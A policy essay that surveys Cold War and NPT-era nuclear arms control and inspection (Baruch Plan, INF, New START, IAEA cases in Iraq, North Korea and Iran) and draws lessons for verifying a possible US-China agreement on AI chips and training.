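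Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials appeal more to self-interest, arguing that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible. Chatham House expects serious governance to emerge only after a crisis, in which case officials who already know each other and share some definitions could move faster.

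A government has more reason to report an incident through the channel if the other side is likely to notice it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting does the government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and disclosed secrets. If the government stays silent and the other side notices the incident, there is a 5 percent chance of retaliation, which would do 100 units of harm. When the other side is certain to notice, the expected harm from silence is 5 units, so reporting is better. When the chance of noticing is only 10 percent, the expected harm is 0.5 units, so the government keeps quiet. The channel should therefore work best for incidents that cross a border and worst for a loss of control inside a secret laboratory, which may be the more important warning. Penalties for failing to report, as Yuyuan Tantian suggested, would help only if somebody eventually discovered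 the failure.

A call may also go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. Routine use might make refusal less likely. If the two governments reported minor incidents every month, each could check the other's reports against its own intelligence and learn something about the other's honesty before much depended on it.

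## Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear arsenals while each was preparing to destroy the other. No court or police force could make either side comply. Their record is therefore probably the closest historical test of whether rivals could keep an agreement like declare-and-hold.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that threatened world security, and would license or inspect the rest.

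*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces Baruch's offer to an earlier American report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee's scientific consultants, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to mine the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. It would spread those plants across several countries so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their scheme relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. Under his plan, the permanent members of the Security Council would also lose their veto in atomic matters.

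The two governments disagreed about what should happen first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow had only American ignorance of its uranium supplies and scientific progress to bargain with. Under the plan, it would have to give up both advantages before Washington decided whether to continue. Andrei Gromyko's Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection first. An AI agreement that required China to declare all its data centres before the United States relaxed any chip controls would have the same flaw.

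Baruch made the Security Council veto the main public issue, but Acheson, Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Council's permission, even by going to war, and if they were unwilling to risk war, winning a vote would not help them.

The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended its chances. Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have shown it where to attack, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb and were not very worried about an arms race because they expected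 their monopoly to last many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan offers little evidence about enforcement, because the two governments never agreed on a limit to enforce. It is better evidence that the side that is ahead will see little reason to bargain if it overestimates its lead.

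### Three inspections or seven

By the late 1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and radioactive fallout from their tests was alarming the public. The two governments began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had lowered its request from about twenty visits a year to seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three.

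Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. As a hypothetical example, if the Soviet Union had 14 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a nuclear test, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 21 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 50 percent chance. If better sensors cut the list to six tremors, three visits would also have a 50 percent chance. Better sensors could therefore have improved detection as much as winning the argument for seven inspections.

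Opponents of a ban also warned that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. AI negotiators can expect similar arguments about hidden data centres, some of them justified.

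The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier. It left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to conduct more than a thousand. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. An AI agreement could end in a similar compromise. Outsiders can tell much more easily whether a company has released a model than whether it is using one internally, so governments might restrict releases and leave internal use alone. That would reduce misuse by the public but do little about AI systems that help build their successors.

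Some underground tests on both sides leaked radioactive material that drifted across borders, which the 1963 treaty prohibited. Each government complained about the other's leaks, but neither left the treaty, presumably because the leaks gave neither side a military advantage.

### What satellites could count

In 1972 the two countries agreed to SALT I, their first limits on long-range weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600.

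Neither agreement provided for inspections, which Moscow had rejected because it feared espionage, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. Satellites could count missile silos reliably because silos are large, take months to dig and cannot be moved. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other side needed to see.

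Washington and Moscow set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss complaints in private. It could not rule on anything, but it resolved some disputes. For example, Moscow complained that shelters over American silos were blocking its satellites' view, and Washington eventually changed them.

The agreement limited launchers partly because each country could count the other's by satellite, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands while they kept to the launcher limits. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if developers obeyed it but made models more capable through better methods or by using more computing power when a model answers questions. The nuclear negotiators had years to notice this problem and write new limits.

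### A radar in Siberia

The ABM Treaty also restricted large radars, because a nationwide missile defence would need them and they take years to build. New radars for early warning of missile attack had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia.

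In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction in the Soviet Union. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, but its design and the direction it faced made this hard to believe. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a probable violation in January 1984 and later called the violation clear. In 1987 Moscow let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished building, then stopped construction. The United States said it would not sign a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. Demolition began the following year.

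The United States took about four years to detect the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow took another six to admit that it violated the ABM Treaty. That was soon enough because the radar never became operational, and a single radar would not have provided a nationwide defence anyway. The same delays would ruin an AI agreement between developers whose capabilities are three to eight months apart.

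The Soviet Union removed the radar without being forced to. Washington had stayed in the treaty and withheld something Moscow wanted, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev's government was seeking better relations and lower military spending. This is encouraging evidence that a rival can correct a violation without a court. But the radar had stood for years under leaders who denied any violation, so the change of leadership may have mattered as much as American pressure. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences after giving six months' notice, as the terms allowed.

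### Inspectors at the factory gate

Washington and Moscow finally agreed to inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, checked the lists in person and watched each other's missiles being destroyed. For 13 years each could make a set number of short-notice visits to declared sites, and each stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile factories.

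Most of the inspection work was simple, such as counting missiles and measuring their length. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case, in which two Soviet missiles looked the same from the outside but only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

The monitors at the factories could check what came out but could not go inside, and finding secret sites still depended on satellites and spies. Washington had wanted broader access. But when Moscow appeared willing to accept very intrusive inspections in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence companies began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own facilities, and the American negotiators scaled back their proposal. An AI developer that demands full access to a rival's data centres should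 expect the rival to demand the same in return.

The ban was also easier to check than a ceiling would have been, because a single banned missile was proof of a violation. The declare-and-hold agreement would permit declared training runs, so an inspector who found a huge cluster running would still have to find out what it was training.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials believed the tests had begun in 2008. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for some other types of missile. According to US intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one, and together these tests gave it a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this, said the missile could not reach 500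 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile defence launchers in Europe.

Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in this case. It found the missile, but years of complaints and sanctions did not persuade Russia to give it up. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed it to build similar missiles but did not remove the Russian ones. Another reason for leaving was that China had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range. Two leading AI countries that limited themselves would likewise worry about a third country catching up.

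### New START and what followed

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. By early 2020 the two countries had carried out 328, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

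On a typical visit to a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and the host country opened the nose. A soft cover hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them. A few such checks could deter a lot of cheating. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles. If inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year, they would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88 percent chance within two years. Random checks work only if the inspected country has declared all its missiles.

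Both governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response. Both governments said they would keep to the main limits, and they seem to have mostly done so, though the State Department said in early 2025 that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during 2024. The limits therefore outlasted the inspections by several years, but both governments became less certain about each other's arsenals.

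In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept the offer. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead, and his officials wanted China included, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The United States and Russia have had no legally binding limits on their arsenals since then.

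China has reason to be reluctant to join a three-way nuclear deal. The Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the other two. An equal ceiling near the American level would let China expand its arsenal enormously, while a freeze would keep it far behind. A freeze on AI training would similarly keep China behind.

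In September the Kremlin called talks with Washington "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in their Shenzhen declaration, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. A working agreement is therefore hard to replace once it lapses, even for governments with fifty years of experience in arms control.

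### Testing the sensors before the treaty

The seismologists who worked on the test ban offer a more hopeful example. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Its job was to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear tests, without deciding whether to ban them. In 1984 it ran a trial in which 37 countries exchanged measurements. Later trials, in 1991 and from 1995, used more detailed data and faster communications, and exposed faults in the system.

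Governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994 and opened it for signature in 1996. Its monitoring system, which drew heavily on the work of the Group of Scientific Experts, now has about 300 stations and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. This technical preparation made it possible to check compliance, but the treaty has never entered into force because several required countries have not ratified it.

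Joint measurements can also clear a country of false suspicion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Many seismologists thought its estimates of Soviet tests were too high because seismic waves travel differently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the results supported the seismologists. An AI monitoring system would need similar calibration because a false accusation, like a real violation, could end an agreement.

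Daley recommends an AI counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts but warns that it could not take two decades. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, is a small start. It examines how to turn shared safety goals into claims that each country could check. The paper can help researchers find common ground, but the Group of Scientific Experts went further by running real equipment together.

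### Why the limits mostly held

The successful agreements limited things that each side could count in the other's arsenal. Silos, submarines and missiles are large, take years to build and have few civilian uses. Inspectors could learn how many there were without learning how they worked. When negotiators could not easily count something, such as warheads in the 1970s, they left it unlimited until they found a way to count it.

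The two countries were also roughly equal by 1972. Each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so extra weapons added little to its security. If one side had secretly deployed 100 warheads above New START's limit, it would have exceeded the limit by about 6 percent and still been unable to destroy the other's submarines at sea. Imperfect monitoring was good enough because a modest violation gave little advantage. In 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, neither side accepted the other's terms. This fits the idea that parity helps, but much else had changed by 1972, including Stalin's death, the invention of spy satellites and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis.

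Each side also had time to respond to a violation, because a build-up large enough to matter would have taken years. Both countries kept spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so each could answer a build-up with one of its own. This threat was believable because carrying it out did not require starting a war. Enforcement depended on this kind of retaliation rather than on a court. The two countries argued over evidence in private commissions, and the injured side then decided for itself whether to complain, withhold cooperation, build more weapons or leave the treaty.

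Retaliation worked much better when the other side wanted to keep cooperating. It helped get the Krasnoyarsk radar removed when Moscow wanted further agreements, but it did not get the 9M729 missile removed when Moscow apparently wanted the missile more than the treaty.

### Where AI resembles this and where it does not

Baker makes the optimistic case for monitoring large training runs through the chips that carry them out. Chip owners would object to revealing where their data centres are and worry about inspectors near valuable secrets. The superpowers accepted similar intrusions when they told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors stand next to missiles whose designs they were hiding. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres need not cost more than the inspections that governments already accept for nuclear material. Baker concludes that the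 foreseeable obstacles could be reduced to ones that arms control has overcome.

For that conclusion to hold, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing models or data, and governments would have to set up a limited monitoring system that they could expand later. Washington and Moscow expanded their nuclear monitoring in this way, beginning with satellites in 1972, accepting inspections for medium-range missiles in 1987, and extending them to long-range missiles in 1991. Chip checks are the larger gap, because inspectors can count warheads under soft covers that hide their design, but nobody yet has an equally simple way to check a data centre without exposing what it holds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that determined states could probably get around monitoring by chips or attached devices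 until there is substantial further research. Interviews and whistleblower protection could start sooner, though how well they would work is uncertain.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to be more cautious about the comparison. AI is already used throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and its risks are less visible than those of nuclear weapons were after Hiroshima. Outsiders can also detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment more easily than an advance in AI. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, so the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish.

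Private ownership is probably the least serious of these problems. Under the INF Treaty, the United States let Soviet monitors watch a privately owned American factory. Today's AI companies are far richer and more influential than that factory's owner was, but a government could still compel them by law to admit monitors.

The most serious difference is probably that a lead in AI may be worth far more than a lead in warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious plateau. If it has none, even a small violation could create a permanent lead that retaliation cannot deter. In late 2026, neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI like the American nuclear monopoly of 1946, and the two are not at parity as Washington and Moscow were in 1972.

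Zaidi and Dafoe also mention differences that make AI easier to control internationally. They argued in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less completely. Relations between the United States and China have been difficult since then, but the two economies still depend on each other in ways that the American and Soviet economies never did.

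### How much a few cases can prove

Nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow show that rivals can sometimes keep limits without a higher authority. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit the agreements with dramatic cuts in both stockpiles since the end of the Cold War. The two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s and have a little over 10,000 now.

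It is harder to know how much of this the treaties caused. The Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia could not afford to maintain its old arsenal. Baker describes a 2002 treaty with no verification of its own and limits that applied for only one day. American intelligence agencies expected Russia to comply anyway, because keeping the extra weapons would have been expensive. Frontier AI brings in revenue, so its developers have no similar reason to cut back.

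The cases are also few and closely related. They involve the same two countries, often the same officials, and treaties that built on earlier ones. Fearon's point about which problems reach serious talks applies here, so the record may make verification look easier than it would be for a technology chosen for control because it is dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they draw more on how officials reasoned than on that outcome.

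Baker reports that the strongest monitoring systems have had no known major failures but have also faced very few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that has caught three cheaters out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, since a system with that rate would catch all three about one time in twenty. The count also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

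## Nuclear inspection and punishment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Washington and Moscow checked each other's arsenals themselves. To stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, professional inspectors check for violations, and violators can be punished through the UN Security Council. Most proposals for an international AI agency use the NPT as their model.

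The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 countries have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it.

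The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The treaty also promises disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to verify it.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

A country first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that hold it. The operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. For any period,

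material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 left. If inspectors measure 590, 10 kilograms appear to be missing, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. But if measurement errors come to 1 percent of what passes through the plant, they amount to 80 kilograms, so the apparent shortage may just be measurement error. For this reason the IAEA also installs cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

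The IAEA made nearly 3,000 inspection visits and other field checks in 2025 and maintained almost 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors check material more often if a country could turn it into a weapon quickly. They aim to check highly enriched uranium every month, and low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, about once a year. An AI inspectorate following the same principle would have to detect a violation well within the three to eight months that separate the leading developers.

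If the inspectors find a discrepancy or cannot do their work, the IAEA's director general reports this to the agency's board of 35 countries. The board votes on whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement. If it finds a breach, it must report the country to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. The IAEA can suspend a member and withdraw technical help, but it cannot impose serious penalties itself.

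### Iraq's hidden buildings

In the 1980s inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, in other buildings at the centre and at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb. The inspectors missed this programme because they normally went only to agreed points where Iraq had declared material.

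After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector helped them, and that June they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The board found Iraq in violation in July, and inspectors spent the next several years dismantling the programme, which had gone undetected for about a decade. The punishment was severe, but it followed the invasion of Kuwait, so it is hard to know what the Council would have done about a nuclear violation alone.

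The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must declare all its activities related to nuclear fuel, including those that involve no nuclear material, and give inspectors broader access, including short-notice visits to undeclared places. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Saudi Arabia has not signed it. Under a text accompanying Saudi Arabia's planned nuclear deal with the United States, inspectors could go anywhere on a declared site, sometimes with two hours' notice, but would have no such right elsewhere, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Those terms might have exposed the hidden work at Tuwaitha, but not the plant at Tarmiya.

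Iraq later became an example of the opposite error, and of how little good inspection restrains a government that does not want to believe the inspectors. By March 2003 IAEA inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams found no revived programme either.

### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the separation plant and analysed the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which the separation process removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. Within months, the inspectors had discovered that the declaration was false, because the samples pointed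 to several operations in different years.

In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, using American satellite photographs as evidence. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. The agency's board found a violation on April 1 and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider withdrawing.

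The United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon, but in 1994 it negotiated a freeze in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a weapon. The Security Council imposed sanctions for the nuclear programme only after that test. In 2024, Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored those sanctions.

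North Korea let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors return in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. The agency has relied mainly on satellite images since then. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Inspectors caught North Korea's plutonium violation 13 years before its first nuclear test, so the main failure was in punishing it. The treaty's withdrawal clause also let North Korea leave with the material and skills it had acquired as a member. A party to the declare-and-hold agreement could likewise leave with its chips and what it had learned from inspecting its rival. The agreement could require that chips bought under it stay open to inspection after a withdrawal, but someone would still have to enforce that requirement.

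### Iran's limits and how they broke down

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work, and in 2006 its board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions.

These helped produce the 2015 deal, in which Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (a weapon needs about 90 percent), keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, remove most of its centrifuges and apply the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months away from having enough material for one bomb, and that the limits lengthened this to about a year. The negotiators made detection easier by slowing down the most dangerous violation. An AI agreement could similarly cap training at a level that would leave any violator far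 from a decisive lead.

President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. No one could punish the United States for this. A year later, Iran began to break the deal's limits. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. By 2025 it had exceeded all of the limits, according to a statement by Britain, France and Germany.

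The Council resolution behind the deal contained an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could not protect the violator. The three European countries used this mechanism in August 2025. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and six old resolutions came back into force that September. Iran called this "illegal and unjustified" and did not comply.

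Snapback is probably the most useful legal idea in this history for an AI agreement. If the United States supplied chips to China in return for inspections, the deliveries could stop automatically after a complaint unless both governments agreed to continue them. But the penalty would work only if China valued the chips more than what it gained from the violation.

### What inspectors can see in Iran now

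On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

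Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in Iran later in 2025. They stopped all field work in February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a second war, and resumed in June with a visit to the Bushehr power plant, as the IAEA (2026) told its board. That month the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, and American officials said Iran would invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again, and Bushehr was still the only place in Iran that inspectors could enter.

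The largest gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a weapon, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of that isotope as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could yield about ten. Inspectors should check it monthly, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), they had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is believed to keep the uranium, but satellite images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

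The board took 15 months to report its finding to the Security Council, though its statute makes the report mandatory. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments explain that the board kept deferring the report to give Iran time to change course, but that Iran's cooperation did not improve. The board voted 23 to 3 to make the report on September 9, 2026. Russia and China voted against it, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out that further punishment is unlikely because either country can veto new measures.

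Iran blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, and it worried that others would misuse information about its programme, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The Western governments reply that no technical reason prevents access and accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They have a point, since Iran was obstructing the agency long before the attacks. But a country that expects another attack has an obvious reason not to show inspectors where its remaining uranium is.

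Until June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's declared stockpile to a fraction of a kilogram, although their monitoring had gaps elsewhere. The attacks that month damaged Iran's enrichment plants far more than sanctions had, but they ended the monitoring of its most dangerous material. This is a problem for proposals to combine inspection of AI data centres with threats to sabotage them. The threat may persuade a government to accept inspectors, but carrying it out could leave the attacker knowing less about what survived.

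These three countries are the treaty's hardest cases, but most members have never given inspectors serious cause for suspicion. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb are part of the reason the number is so low, though it is difficult to say how large a part.

### Controlling supply

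Inspection is easier when a country needs foreign help to build a secret plant. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agreed to sell listed materials and equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Since 1992 they have also generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

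The controls slowed countries down but could be evaded. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch firm, supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had parts made in ordinary workshops, including one in Malaysia, and the people making them could plausibly say they did not know what the parts were for.

AI chips have some of the same properties.

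| | Nuclear weapons material | Advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest step | Enriching uranium or separating plutonium | Making the chips, which TSMC dominates, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells |
| Cooperation among rivals | The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the suppliers' group | The United States and its partners restrict sales to China |
| Ease of counting | Powders and liquids are hard to measure exactly | Each chip is a separate object and can carry a serial number |
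| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years at the frontier |
| Civil demand | Mostly electricity, medicine and research | Nearly every industry |

Chips become outdated quickly, which helps those trying to control them. If the best chip becomes twice as fast every two years, 100,000 hidden chips will do the work of only 25,000 new ones after four years. A smuggler therefore has to keep smuggling chips, whereas a stolen bomb's worth of plutonium remains useful. But chips are so numerous that small accounting errors matter. If 1 percent of the chips in a registry of 5 million were unaccounted for, those 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days, at the speed assumed earlier for smuggled chips.

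The lack of cooperation between rivals is a more serious weakness. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither depended on the other for its own. American chip controls are aimed at China itself, which gives China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, chip production will no longer have the concentration that makes chips look easier to control than uranium.

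The NPT offers technology in return for inspection, and chip controls could work similarly. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers used their chips, narrower limits on use could replace some bans on whole countries. Companies would sell more, and the buying country would have something to lose by violating the terms. This seems a better basis for an agreement than the present controls, but it depends on checks that nobody has yet shown to work against a determined government.

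### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority similar to the IAEA for work on superintelligence. It would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, test whether they met safety standards and limit their deployment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the next month that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only governments could create it.

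The best argument for such an agency is that it would give rivals evidence that none of them controls. A Chinese developer has little reason to trust METR or American intelligence, and an American developer has little reason to trust Chinese officials. Inspectors from many countries, with published methods and permanent laboratories, could earn more trust than any of these. They would not always have to find a hidden project, because an AI treaty could make refusing inspection a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear agreements, others can presume that a country that refuses inspection is hiding a violation.

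An agency would also have something physical to inspect. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. They think agreements on sharing chips or knowledge would be about as verifiable as earlier ones on civil nuclear energy. They say rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion despite assuming that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres.

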